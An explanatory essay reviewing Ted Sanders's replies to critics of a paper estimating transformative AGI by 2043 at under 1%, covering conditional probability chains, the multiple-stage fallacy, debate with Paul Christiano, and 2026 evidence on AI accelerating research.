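# Ted Sanders's replies to critics of the paper that put transformative AGI by 2043 at under 1%

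## The ten-step estimate and the objection it invited

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as broadly capable as a person. Forecasts of its arrival differ by decades, and forecasters disagree about how to make them. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used an unusually explicit method. They listed ten things that would have to go right, put a probability on each, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%. Sanders posted the paper on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, on 6 June 2023. The forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page shows 92 comments on the paper, and Sanders answers critics in many of them.

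The paper was a contest entry. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, offered $225,000 for six essays that might change the views of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. One of the two set questions asked for the probability of AGI by 1 January 2043. Open Philanthropy (2023) disclosed that its judges' answers ranged from about 10% to about 45%, so even the most sceptical judge's estimate was about 25 times the paper's. The two authors admitted that disagreeing so strongly with the judges might be a poor way to win, and their paper was not among the winners. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, counted 135 submissions and added that a different panel could reasonably have picked other winners, so the result is weak evidence about the quality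 of the argument.

Ted Sanders was then a research engineer at OpenAI, but he wrote in a personal capacity. He had a doctorate in applied physics from Stanford and had spent some years advising semiconductor companies. He had also done well in forecasting competitions, placing first among about 1,000 entrants in a 2014 contest on US economic output. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who had a PhD in bioinformatics, was director of AI product at the drug company GSK. In January 2020 he had warned in print that the new coronavirus in Wuhan might become a pandemic and kill tens of millions. When a critic asked how much the forecasting record should count, Sanders played it down as mostly common sense, time invested and luck.

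### What counts as transformative AGI

By AGI, Open Philanthropy meant something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this *transformative AGI* to distinguish it from plain AGI, which may be expensive to run or good at some jobs and bad at others. They set human cost at $25 an hour, including computation, a share of training costs, and a robot body where the job needs one. They chose this generous figure, which is above the 90th percentile of labour income worldwide, so that their conclusion would not rest on a technicality about price. They also required that the systems be in use on a large scale before the deadline.

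Much impressive technology would fail this test. A machine as intelligent as a person that advises governments and writes well-cited scientific papers would not count if it needed outsized computing resources. Self-driving vehicles that take over every driving job would not count either, nor would AI that cheaply does half of all human work. Sanders said in the thread that he would have given higher odds for a looser target, such as AI as smart as humans or AI that more than doubles world output.

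One commenter thought the authors had estimated the wrong thing. Open Philanthropy had noted alongside its definition that its real interest was the existential threat from advanced AI, and an expensive superhuman system might pose that threat without cheap labour or robots. The commenter calculated that removing the steps for cost and robots raises the estimate to about 4%, and removing chip production as well raises it to 9%. The authors had anticipated this reading. They granted that cost hardly matters to a single catastrophic attack, but assumed the judges were worried about AI doing ordinary work in bulk. That interpretation is defensible, but it doesn't support their conclusion, which expresses a fair degree of certainty that the fundamental problems of AI alignment and existential risk will not be pressing within twenty years. Since they had conceded that cost hardly matters to a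 one-off attack, a forecast about the price of labour cannot rule out that risk.

### The ten steps

The method, a *conditional chain*, is to estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded, then multiply the probabilities. The last five steps concern *derailments*, events that would delay transformative AGI past 2043.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
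|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 1.06% |
| No derailment by human regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
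| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

The paper gives the five technical steps about a 1.06% chance of all succeeding and puts the chance of avoiding all five derailments at about 38%. Multiplying the two gives 0.4%. The estimate is low mainly because of the technical steps, since it would still be only about 1% with every derailment ruled out.

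The lowest estimate, 16% for running costs, is based on the human brain. The authors guessed that a brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS, the usual measure of computing speed). At 2023 prices, an AGI that needed that much computation would cost around $1 million an hour, so reaching $25 would require a reduction of nearly five orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. They expected hardware improvements to provide about two of these at most. The rest would have to come from software that needs much less computation than a brain. They were unsure how much AGI would need, and gave an 80% chance that it would be within four orders of magnitude of the brain's computation, in either direction.

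They weighed rapid recent progress in algorithms against a list of easier problems that were taking a long time to solve. Researchers in 2023 still could not make a simulated worm with 302 neurons crawl, and about $100 billion of spending on self-driving had not noticeably affected the taxi job market. The learning step concerns how long an AGI would take to learn. People need decades to become chemists or lawyers, mostly by trying something, seeing the result and trying again, and an AI chef cannot bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a human chef can. An AGI that arrived in the late 2030s and had to learn everything that way would not be ready by 2043. They gave the robot step 60% because robots were still much worse than human bodies but improving. The difficulty of chip production depends on how many silicon wafers AGI needs, since making about 100,000 would be easy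 and making a billion would be nearly impossible.

Each derailment figure is the estimated chance that an event won't delay transformative AGI beyond 2043, not the chance that the event won't happen. The 95% for depressions combines a 10% chance of a depression over two decades with a guess that half of such depressions would cause that delay. The 70% for war relies on the risk that China invades Taiwan and most of the world's AI chip production stops. For regulation, also 70%, the authors expected governments to act as workers became frightened and security services alarmed. Delay by AI covers the case in which an expensive superintelligence advises people to slow down.

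### Multiplying without independence

One commenter wrote that probabilities can be multiplied only if they are independent. That is a mistake about the rule, though the worry behind it is a fair one. A *conditional probability* is the chance of an event given that certain other events have happened. Suppose A has a 50% chance. B also has a 50% chance taken alone, but 80% if A happens (and so 20% if A does not). Both then happen 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time. Multiplying the two standalone figures gives 25%, which is wrong. In symbols:

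P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

A longer chain works the same way, with each new factor conditional on all the earlier ones. The steps don't have to be independent, because the conditional probabilities already account for any correlation. The steps can also go in any order, as long as the forecaster conditions consistently, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that a few of theirs might read more naturally in another order.

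The error from getting the conditions wrong grows quickly with the number of steps. Ten steps at 50% each give about 0.1%. If every step after the first should instead be 80% once the earlier ones have succeeded, the result is 6.7%, almost seventy times as high. The formula behind the 0.4% is sound, and the dispute is about whether the authors actually assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded when they chose each of the ten probabilities.

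### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the habit of listing many stages, multiplying estimates for them and arriving at a falsely low probability. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets stood at 75%, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument that a commenter quoted to Sanders.

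Two causes come up most often. One is using estimates that are not fully conditional on the earlier stages. Silver probably pictured the late contests as they looked in the summer of 2015, when Trump seemed weak, rather than as they would look after Trump had won for months. Yudkowsky adds that knowing the rule only partly protects against this mistake, because people who imagine a surprising success shift their views less than people who watch one happen. The other cause is missing alternative routes, which can make a listed stage unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight in Silver's last stage.

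Yudkowsky says another cause is that people drift toward middling probabilities, which is relevant to what Sanders later asked of critics. To match the markets in March 2016, a forecaster had to put roughly 80% and 90% on the last two stages, and those numbers seem too confident to anyone who has read about overconfidence. People who are unwilling to give such high probabilities can push their estimate for almost anything toward zero by adding stages, and Yudkowsky says this works even when readers supply the numbers themselves.

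Not everyone accepts that this is a fallacy. The blogger Jeff Kaufman (jefftk), whose estimate of the odds that cryonics works was the example Yudkowsky scorned most, defended estimating by stages in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. A comment under Sanders's post pointed out that businesses routinely forecast this way, for example to estimate how many website visitors will buy something, and do better than by guessing the total directly. But a business can check each stage against last month's visitors, while there are no past AGI transitions to check against, so the comparison supports the method more than it supports these ten inputs.

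### The defence the authors made in advance

Sanders and Allyn-Feuer anticipated the objection. They concede in their summary that a ten-factor framework is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they discuss Silver's Trump forecast themselves. They name the two usual causes of estimates that are too low, neglecting parallel paths and letting conditional probabilities drift toward unconditional ones, and deny making either mistake.

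Their answer to the objection about parallel paths is that the steps are generic. "We invent algorithms" covers any algorithm, and the only specific assumption is that transformative AGI by 2043 will run on transistors, powered by electricity and built in expensive factories. This accounts for rival ways of completing a step, but it accounts less fully for routes that skip a step or for extreme events that speed things up, which one critic later called "rerailments".

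On conditioning, they listed the estimates that changed once they assumed a world on track for transformative AGI:

- They expected far faster construction of chip factories and power plants, and much cheaper and more efficient chips. Their unconditional odds for both were substantially lower.
- They put the risk of disruption by regulation, by war and by engineered pandemics higher.
- They put the risk from natural pandemics lower.

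So they did condition their estimates. The assumption raised the technical odds and mostly worsened the political ones. But the list doesn't include the size of each change, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the 46% for chips and power moved far enough.

They offered two further checks. The first runs the same framework to the year 2100 and gives 41%, with most factors at 90% or more and the learning step dropped as no longer a constraint. This shows that the framework can produce a high number and that they will write down high probabilities when they believe them, but not that the 2043 figures are right. The second is an appendix arguing that 0.4% is less bold than it sounds. They list 20 futures without transformative AGI and 2 with it, which would make 9% a neutral starting point, but they admit that someone who listed 20 with it and 2 without could start from 91%, so the list does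 little to support their argument.

### "Supply your own"

The authors also put their model online and asked readers to change it. Anyone who thought a step unnecessary could set its probability to 100%. Anyone who thought several steps were so correlated that they amounted to one could keep the least likely and set the others to 100%. Doing this for all five technical steps gives 16%, or about 6% after including the derailments. Sanders told one commenter that deleting the robot step still leaves the estimate under 1%. Deleting the software steps and every derailment gives about 4%. To pass 10%, the authors suggested doubling every technical probability, capped at 100%, and removing delay by human or AI decision, which gives about 14%.

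In the post, Sanders asked anyone who disagreed to "supply your own preferred probabilities (or framework modifications)", since tearing down is easier than building up. He pasted or repeated that request in at least five replies. The request was reasonable, because saying only "too low" gives others nothing to examine, unlike a specific probability such as 90% for chip production.

Critics who think 16% should be 60% can easily answer Sanders's request for their own estimates, but those who think the ten steps divide the problem badly have to build a rival model first. A reader who fills in ten cautious numbers may just be reproducing the tendency toward middling probabilities that Yudkowsky described. Sanders asked Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and the most detailed critic in the thread, only for probabilities within the paper's framework. Christiano replied that he did not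 know what the events referred to well enough to assign them probabilities.

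## Whether conditional estimates answer the correlation objection

The commenter who objected that forecasters may multiply only independent probabilities was thinking of low running costs and a big expansion of chip and power production, which tend to go together. Sanders agreed about the correlation, calling AI progress, running costs and the amount of manufacturing needed "massively correlated", but said that the 46% for chips and power already assumed success in the earlier steps. Without that assumption, his estimate for chip production would have been "much, much lower".

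The paper's calculations support Sanders. For the chip step, he and Allyn-Feuer assume chips 100 times as cost-effective and energy-efficient as the best of 2023, and AGIs that need about a thousandth of a brain's computation. Running enough AGIs to do a tenth of the world's work would then take between 300,000 and 30 million silicon wafers. If each AGI needed a whole brain's computation, the same work would take about 3 billion wafers or more, and they put the chance of making more than a billion at 2%. They don't give an unconditional figure, but assuming the earlier successes clearly raised their estimate a great deal, which answers the objection as the commenter stated it.

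### Five normal variables

Christiano's stronger objection was about whether every step is necessary. The multiplication rule gives the chance that all the steps happen, which equals the chance of transformative AGI only if all of them are necessary. The authors state this condition when they introduce the method, but making the estimates conditional can't show that it is met.

His analogy used five independent normal variables, quantities that follow a bell curve and so come out above their mean half the time. All five come out above their means (1/2)^5 of the time, or 1 time in 32. But their sum comes out above its own mean half the time, because a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. Someone who answers "1 in 32" when asked about the sum has wrongly required all five to be high. The conditional probabilities behind that answer are correct, because the variables are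 independent and each has a 50% chance of being high regardless of the others.

Correlation narrows the gap without closing it. Suppose every pair of variables has a correlation of 0.5. The first is above its mean half the time. Given that, the second is above its mean 2/3 of the time, and the later ones 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6 of the time, each given success in all the earlier ones. These are exact conditional probabilities, and their product is

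1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 = 1/6

or about 17%. The sum is still above its mean 50% of the time.

Sanders replied to the analogy with "We do not believe this", as he did to four other views that Christiano had attributed to the authors. He added that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, not unconditional ones. Christiano said he understood this, but rightly objected that "Talking about conditional probabilities doesn't help." He argued that problems such as slow learning or scarce chips make AGI harder without making it impossible, so a forecaster should add up the difficulties and ask whether the total is too much. Similarly, the critic who proposed "rerailments" thought that better algorithms, faster learning, lower running costs and better robot control all looked like parts of one underlying trend, and that dividing the problem differently might give a very different answer.

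The analogy doesn't show that the true chance is anywhere near 50%. The sum reaches its target half the time only because the target is set at the mean. If transformative AGI needs far more progress than anyone should expect by 2043, adding up the factors will also give a low probability. How much the paper's method understates the chance depends on how far strength in one step can make up for weakness in another.

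### What the 60% for algorithms measures

Christiano's main example was the trade-off between algorithms and computation. He guessed that the machine learning methods of 2013 could do more or less anything that those of 2023 could, given much more computation and some fiddling. If so, nobody can say whether the algorithms for AGI exist without also saying how much computation they may use. He asked what event the 60% for algorithms referred to, since the authors multiplied it by separate figures for learning and for running costs.

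He found a problem with each reading of the 60% that he tried. The authors had based the figure partly on how long easier problems, such as self-driving, were taking. If the 60% is the chance that algorithms will work with unlimited computation, that record is weak evidence, because nobody has seen how hard those problems are when computation is plentiful. If it is the chance that algorithms will work with about as much computation as a brain uses, the record is still poor evidence, because the systems that struggled had far less.

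Sanders replied that the remaining 40% was the chance that by 2043 there would be no algorithms able to learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute". He thought estimates above 60% were completely reasonable but struggled to justify anything near 100%. It seemed clear to him that the algorithms and data for AGI did not yet exist.

This rules out the unlimited-computation reading but creates an overlap, because the learning step is also about time and the running-cost step is also about computation. For running costs, the paper assigned equal 10% chances to ten levels of computing need, from less than a hundred-thousandth of a brain to 100,000 brains or more. An AGI that needs thousands of brains' worth of computation arguably fails the "realistic" test in the first step, so it shouldn't count as a failure again in the third. Excluding the three highest levels,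 all above 100 brains, would raise the 16% for running costs to about 23%. This correction would lift the final estimate only from 0.4% to about 0.6%. Sanders didn't say where "realistic" ends, so the size of the overlap is unclear.

Sanders also asked Christiano to name a 2013 algorithm that could produce AGI with enough computation. A different commenter proposed using a physically impossible computer to train one enormous model, with about 10^50 operations, to predict all the data humans have ever produced and play every game, then fine-tuning it for particular tasks. The commenter gave this a 50% chance of working with 2013 algorithms and an 80% chance with 2023 algorithms. Sanders restated the proposal in detail to check his understanding and put the chance of getting AGI on the first try at 0.0%, rounded to the nearest tenth of a percent.

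The paper's estimates for training an AGI go up to about 10^35 operations, so this thought experiment has no direct bearing on 2043. But it helps explain why the two sides couldn't agree about the 60%. The commenter believed AGI would follow once there was enough computation, while Sanders thought something was missing that even an absurd amount of computation would not supply, at least not quickly. Nobody can run the experiment, and neither had much evidence about what would happen at that scale.

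### How much trade-off the paper captures

Christiano suggested estimating several quantities and then finding the chance that their product is large enough. Sanders agreed "100%" and said the paper did exactly this by averaging over a wide range of computing needs. He thought the real disagreement was over how much probability to give the low end of that range.

Sanders's answer is good for running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combine ten levels of computing need with five levels of improvement in chips, then add up the probabilities of the combinations that bring the cost below $25 an hour. This allows good software to make up for weak hardware, and the reverse. A tenfold improvement in chips is enough if an AGI needs a hundred-thousandth of a brain's computation, and a thousandfold improvement is enough if it needs a thousandth. Christiano added a note to his first comment admitting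 that part of his criticism of this step had been unfair, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did consider AI much more efficient than a brain.

The chip step also allows for different levels of need. The authors give equal weight to seven levels, from under 100,000 wafers to over a billion, and estimate the chance of meeting each. They do the same for power plants. The chance of meeting both needs falls from 98% at the lowest level to under 1% at the highest, and averages 46%.

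The two steps are less well connected to each other. More than nine-tenths of the 16% for running costs comes from cases in which an AGI needs less than a thousandth of a brain's computation. AGIs that efficient would need only about 300,000 to 3 million wafers of chips to do a tenth of the world's work. Yet three of the seven levels in the chip step are 100 million wafers or more. Demand gets that high only because of training, which would then push costs over the limit too. Renting 100 million wafers' worth of chips all year, at the authors' assumed $2.50 an hour per chip, would add more than $100 to each hour of AGI labour.

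If passing the running-cost step means that an AGI costs less than $25 an hour, including its share of training, those three levels should drop out of the calculation. The 46% would then become 79%, and the final estimate would rise by less than a factor of two, to about 0.7%. Sanders could reply that the running-cost step covers only the cost of running an AGI, so the estimate has to account for the cost of training elsewhere.

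The algorithm, learning and robot steps have no such tables, and the paper captures much less of the correlation there. Sanders himself acknowledged that it misses one connection, because the learning step is "heavily entangled" with the date AGI arrives. Slow learning would not be an obstacle if AGI existed today, he wrote, but an AGI developed in 2038 would have only about four years to learn nearly every human job. Christiano wondered whether the authors had in mind a range of delays, perhaps with a 40% chance of one to ten years and a 30% chance of ten to twenty. A ten-year delay could still leave time before 2043 if the algorithm were found in 2028, but not if it were found in 2038.

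A single conditional probability can average over early and late arrivals of suitable hardware. But the argument for the 40% assumes a late arrival, because the authors expected hardware for human-scale models only shortly before 2043. If AGI needs a thousandth of a brain's computation, as it does in nearly all the cases that pass the running-cost step, suitable hardware could arrive years earlier and leave more time for learning.

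### Why Christiano gave no probabilities

Christiano went through the steps to explain why he couldn't give the probabilities that Sanders had asked for:

- **Algorithms:** the step seemed to ignore the cost of computation, although in most fields finding efficient algorithms is nearly the whole problem.
- **Learning:** he couldn't tell how this differed from the cost of running the algorithms.
- **Running costs:** taken alone, AI that does a person's work for under $25 an hour seemed to imply the conclusion already.
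- **Robots:** very powerful AI could manage with existing robot bodies, while weak AI would need bodies far better than human ones.
- **Chips and power:** the amount needed depends on how good the algorithms are.
- **Derailments:** these seemed to be influences on the earlier estimates rather than separate events.

The complaint about algorithms was partly out of date, since Sanders had just said that he meant realistic amounts of computation. The complaint about robots was stronger. The paper's full title for that step includes the possibility that "robot bodies are not necessary", but its 60% is only the chance that suitable robots will be available. Readers who think robots are unnecessary can enter 100%, but that still leaves out the middle case, in which better AI lowers the standard that robots have to meet.

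Sanders thought he and Christiano might have found an important disagreement. He doubted that existing robots could do most human jobs, even with human-level AGI controlling them. He pointed out that few companies use remotely operated robots, although plenty of people around the world would control one for $1 an hour. Christiano replied that by "powerful" he had meant AI well above human level, and that human-level AGI would indeed need cheap, human-like bodies. So they agreed about human-level AI, but the dependence between the two steps remained.

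Christiano could have chosen definitions and given rough numbers, which would have made it easier to see where he disagreed. He also didn't offer a rival overall estimate. But by entering ten numbers, he would have accepted that all ten steps were necessary, which he disputed.

### Whether dropping a step means certainty

Another critic told Sanders that some of the steps, including faster learning and more chips, were unnecessary. This critic also thought "sufficient algorithms" and "sufficient compute" were unhelpful categories, because each depends on the other. Sanders replied that neither fast learning nor enough chips was "100.0% guaranteed", so it helped to assign them probabilities. He thought removing a step from the framework meant assuming it had a 100% chance of success.

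The arithmetic is correct, but a critic can delete a step without believing that it will happen, because they may think AGI could be achieved without it. Each factor in the product should be the chance that the step either happens or turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose fast learning has a 40% chance of happening and, if it doesn't happen, there is a 50% chance that AGI could manage without it. The factor should then be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%, rather than the paper's 40% or the critic's 100%.

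Sanders's reply works better for chips than for learning. Despite its name, the step "we massively scale production of chips and power" includes cases in which the world needs no more chip production than it already has. Two of its seven levels require no growth, and the paper gives each a 98% chance of success once power is included. As Sanders said, a critic who thinks existing production is enough therefore disagrees about how likely those levels are. That critic would need to be very confident to replace 46% with 100%. The learning step has no similar allowance. The paper says that transformative AGI by 2043 "depends critically" on new training methods, and its 40% is the chance of finding them. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy well before it could learn as quickly as a person. Anyone who shares that view can drop the learning step while thinking that fast learning is unlikely.

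### Error bars on the 0.4%

Some readers accepted the framework but thought the result needed a margin of error. One argued that uncertainty grows with each added step, so nobody should put much trust in the final figure, however carefully the authors chose each input. Another suggested, half joking, a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 50%.

Sanders didn't think such an interval made sense. He argued that transformative AGI will either arrive by 2043 or not, and that the 0.4% "already reflects our uncertainty" about which. He didn't see what a second layer of probabilities would add, though he allowed that it could be useful to describe how much a forecast would change with new information. Another commenter replied that the second layer is useful for that reason. It helps people decide whether more research is worth paying for, since research can reduce some kinds of uncertainty and not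 others. The commenter also noted that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had argued in debates of the 1980s and 1990s that such second-order probabilities weren't needed.

Sanders is right about a single bet on a yes-or-no event. A forecaster who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 10% or 30% should bet as if it were 20%. But uncertainty about the inputs can change the final estimate as well as its margin of error. Suppose five steps each have a 40% chance, so the chance of all five is 1.0%. Now suppose the forecaster reached 40% by giving equal weight to a pessimistic view of technology, in which every step has a 20% chance, and an optimistic view, in which every step has a 60% chance. The chance of all five is 0.03% on the pessimistic view and 7.8% on the optimistic view, so the average is 3.9%, nearly four times the original estimate.

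Correct conditional estimates would account for the correlation between steps. Success in the first step is evidence for the optimistic view, so the second step should get 50% rather than 40%, and later steps should rise toward 60%. Sanders's position therefore holds only if he and his coauthor revised their view of how hard the whole problem is after each imagined success. They raised their estimates for chips and power, but they didn't explain how much success with algorithms should reduce the general pessimism they drew from slow progress on driving and robots.

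The half-joking interval is also inconsistent with an estimate of 0.4%. A 95% interval with equal tails that reaches 50% leaves a 2.5% chance that the right figure is 50% or higher. That chance alone adds at least 1.25 percentage points to the average, so anyone who took the interval seriously would have to reject the paper's headline of less than 1%.

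## Whether AI would speed up its own prerequisites

Several critics thought the paper overlooked AI itself as a cause of correlation. If researchers find the algorithms for AGI, the resulting systems can help make computation cheaper, improve robots and build more chip factories. One commenter asked why an AI good enough to pass the first step couldn't invent the faster learning methods that the second step requires.

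Another commenter checked whether the later estimates assumed success in the earlier steps, using depressions as an example. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their 10% risk estimate on about 200 years of US history, in which they counted one depression that slowed technology, and they applied the same figure to a world on track for transformative AGI. But AI in such a world would do perhaps a fifth of human work before it became cheap and able to do nearly all of it. The commenter expected a severe depression to be far less likely in that economy than in the past, and had a similar complaint about the estimate for chip production.

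The commenter also doubted that half of all depressions would push transformative AGI past 2043, and suggested that only about one financial crisis in ten would. The size of AI models, the amount of training data and the strength of chess programs had all kept growing through past crises. Removing the risk of depression altogether raises the final estimate only from 0.40% to 0.42%, but the example suggests that the paper's other estimates may also rely too heavily on history.

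### What early AGI could help to build

Sanders agreed "wholeheartedly" that a world with cheap AGI at scale would look wildly different, and that history might be a poor guide to it. But he argued that if an early AGI takes 3 × 10^30 to 3 × 10^35 operations to train, it cannot help build the computers that train it. Only its predecessors could help, such as better narrow AI or human-level AGI that is expensive to run. He didn't expect these to cause an "insane productivity explosion" in the construction of chip factories and power plants.

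This is right about the first AGI, but Sanders used the wrong figures. The paper estimates that one AGI training run would take 10^27 to 10^32 operations. The range in his reply is the paper's estimate of a year's training for a whole AI workforce, which it counts as about 1,000 such runs. The first AGI would need roughly a thousandth of the computation he cited, and could exist well before the hardware for the full workforce.

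How long an early AGI could spend working on the remaining steps depends on how fast computing capacity grows. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, put recent growth at a tripling every year. At that rate, the AGI would have a little over six years before capacity grew a thousandfold. Six years is short for heavy industry, though. The paper allows three to five years to build a new chip factory, about four for a thermal power plant and about ten for a nuclear one.

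The commenter replied that a world heading for AGI by 2043 should already have very capable and useful AI by 2030 or 2035, unless most of the progress comes in a sudden jump at the end. Sanders answered, "No, I actually fully agree with you." He didn't expect a sudden jump, and he thought the AI systems of the 2030s would speed up progress. Their remaining disagreement was about how much those systems would help.

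Sanders expected AI to help about as much as computers already had. He thought a software engineer in 2023 was many times as productive as one in the 1990s, though he admitted this was an unsubstantiated guess. The paper supports the same view with older examples. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, yet British economic growth per person never exceeded 1% a year in the 1700s. Chip-design software helped engineers design better chips, but the number of transistors per chip kept to its earlier trend. These examples show that a technology can help improve itself without causing runaway growth. They are weaker evidence about AI that can do research, because steam engines could not design better steam engines.

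### When 400 employees do the work of 800

Sanders expected only modest acceleration. As an example, he imagined that AI cheaply automated half the work at OpenAI, which he thought had about 400 employees. They could then do the work of 800, which he called great but not "path-breaking". The company would spend more on whatever had become cheap, but the parts that were still hard to automate would hold it back. Even if labour cost nothing, AI researchers would need chips for their experiments, so the supply of chips would limit progress.

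He then imagined human-level AGI that cost as much as a person. He pointed out that companies could hire the millions of smart people who work on something other than AI, but don't. "We're not limited by brains," he said. "We're limited by willingness to spend." He admitted that this was a massive simplification, because people can't be copied or quickly improved.

The commenter asked why Sanders considered only OpenAI. They thought AI that could cheaply automate half of all work would attract enormous new investment, including more money for chips. They also thought AGI at a human wage would be far more useful than another employee. Working day and night might alone make it three or four times as productive. Companies could also copy it, move it between fields and hire or dismiss it instantly, and it could teach other AIs what it learned.

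Sanders agreed that AI would have immense economic value before it became transformative. But he supposed that AI research was an equal mix of labour and capital, with diminishing returns. In that case, even a fourfold increase in the productivity of labour might not change much in the long run. He gave no formula, but a standard production function can illustrate the idea:

output = A × capital^0.5 × labour^0.5

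Here A stands for everything else that affects productivity. With capital fixed, four times the labour gives 4^0.5 = 2 times the output. Going from 400 employees to the equivalent of 800 gives only about 1.4 times the output, and a tenfold increase in output requires a hundredfold increase in labour.

The same formula shows why the commenter's point about investment matters. If capital quadruples along with labour, output quadruples instead of doubling. Copying AI could increase labour far more than fourfold, but each copy uses chips that are then unavailable for experiments. Sanders's argument is therefore strongest when the supply of chips is fixed, and weaker when investors respond to useful AI by paying for more chips.

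Even doubling the speed of research could matter a lot for a forecast with a deadline. If the doubling began at the start of 2030, the 13 years to 2043 would contain 26 years of progress at the old pace. For the steps that depend on research, that is like moving the deadline to 2056.

### A guess of 3% for 2053

A commenter wondered whether the probability would rise steeply soon after 2043, since even expensive AGI should be able to help with robots, chips and energy over the following ten years. Sanders agreed that AGI by 2043 was much more likely than transformative AGI, and that it would "rapidly accelerate progress". He guessed, "without much thought", that the probability for 2053 was 3%. The paper's estimate for 2100 is 41%.

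He expected the probability of transformative AGI to rise slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. Ten more years would give people time to build factories, make algorithms efficient, collect training data, learn from slow feedback in the real world and recover from setbacks. He said the faster rise might not start within 20 years, and that he was "much more open-minded about forty".

The guess is more than seven times the estimate for 2043, so the result is very sensitive to the pace of progress. Doubling research speed from 2030 would have less effect than 13 extra years, because some steps, such as waiting for concrete to set, would take just as long. Sanders also said that his estimates already included some acceleration. But if they included too little, correcting them could easily raise the 2043 estimate above 1%.

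The 3% guess for 2053 is also hard to reconcile with his belief that AGI would rapidly accelerate progress. The paper gives a 60% chance that suitable algorithms will exist by 2043. If the 3% is right, at most one in 20 of the futures with those algorithms by 2043 will have transformative AGI by 2053. The guess was offhand and shouldn't carry much weight, but it implies that AGI would usually take more than a decade to become cheap and widespread.

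### The disagreement about self-improvement

Sanders suggested to Christiano that they disagreed most about how quickly AI would improve itself. If it improved slowly, the world might look much as the paper described, but if it improved quickly, the paper's conditional probabilities would seem "too low and too independent". Christiano replied, "I think this seems right", and later wrote that automating research and development would "radically shorten timelines to AGI".

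He described how this might happen even if AI learned no more efficiently than people. People can do research after about 20 years of experience. An AI running at ten times human speed could get the same experience in two years, if most of the relevant work could also be sped up tenfold. It could then help to automate physical work, however hard that was. Sanders accepted that AI might become excellent at AI research and then quickly learn jobs such as teaching children to swim, but he didn't think this was likely enough to justify a much higher estimate.

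This disagreement is especially important because the paper's steps for algorithms, learning and running costs, which all depend heavily on software, have a combined probability of only 3.8%. Raising those three steps alone to 100% would lift the final estimate from 0.4% to about 10%, compared with about 0.9% if only chips and power were raised to 100%. Slow construction is an obstacle, but it can't keep the estimate under 1% if AI research speeds up enough to solve the other problems.

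### What had happened by mid-2026

The commenter was right that capable predecessors would arrive early. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete at least half the time, measured by how long a human professional needs. In July 2026 Wiblin reported that this length was doubling every four months, and that the best models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. METR could no longer design standard tasks hard enough to find their limit. The tasks are clearly specified and cover software, computer security and machine learning, so the results bear on whether AI can do parts of AI research, but they don't measure how much faster the research as a whole is going.

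Progress did get faster on a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI performance on 40 benchmarks. According to Wiblin, the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast from September 2024, though some other analyses of the data show a smaller change. The speedup coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. This suggests that it came from a better way of building AI, but the index does not measure how much AI itself contributed.

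The AI company Anthropic said that its model, Claude, wrote 80% of the company's code and was a key contributor to making itself smarter. Reports from inside AI companies are hard to interpret, however. METR (2026) reviewed a February 2026 risk report by Anthropic and found that a survey of how staff used AI provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also criticised Anthropic's argument for missing the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. Sanders's critics had this possibility in mind in 2023.

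Faster coding might not speed up research by the same amount. Wiblin pointed out that coding is only one part of AI research and takes up less of people's time as AI does more of it. The messier parts could lag by many years. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion in 2026, similarly argued that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can speed up research only up to a limit. Companies might test product ideas more quickly but find good ones about as often as before. A strict bottleneck is more limiting than the formula above, in which more labour always adds something.

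None of this evidence concerns the construction of factories or power plants, and the evidence on chips supports both sides. Wiblin put the AI industry's capital spending in 2026 at about $600 billion, so useful AI did attract the investment that the commenter predicted. But chips remained scarce. The price of renting Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, had risen by half since December 2025, and the number of complex machines that print chips was growing by only about 20% a year.

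If wafer output kept pace with the machines and grew 20% a year for 15 years, it would rise from roughly 2 million advanced wafers in 2022 to about 31 million a year by the late 2030s. The paper gives only a 10% chance of meeting a need for 100 million wafers, which it translates into 20 million a year over five years. AI would have to take about two-thirds of the larger output to meet that need. That would be a huge shift away from phones and laptops, but it wouldn't require AI to speed up construction.

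### The bet with Matthew Barnett

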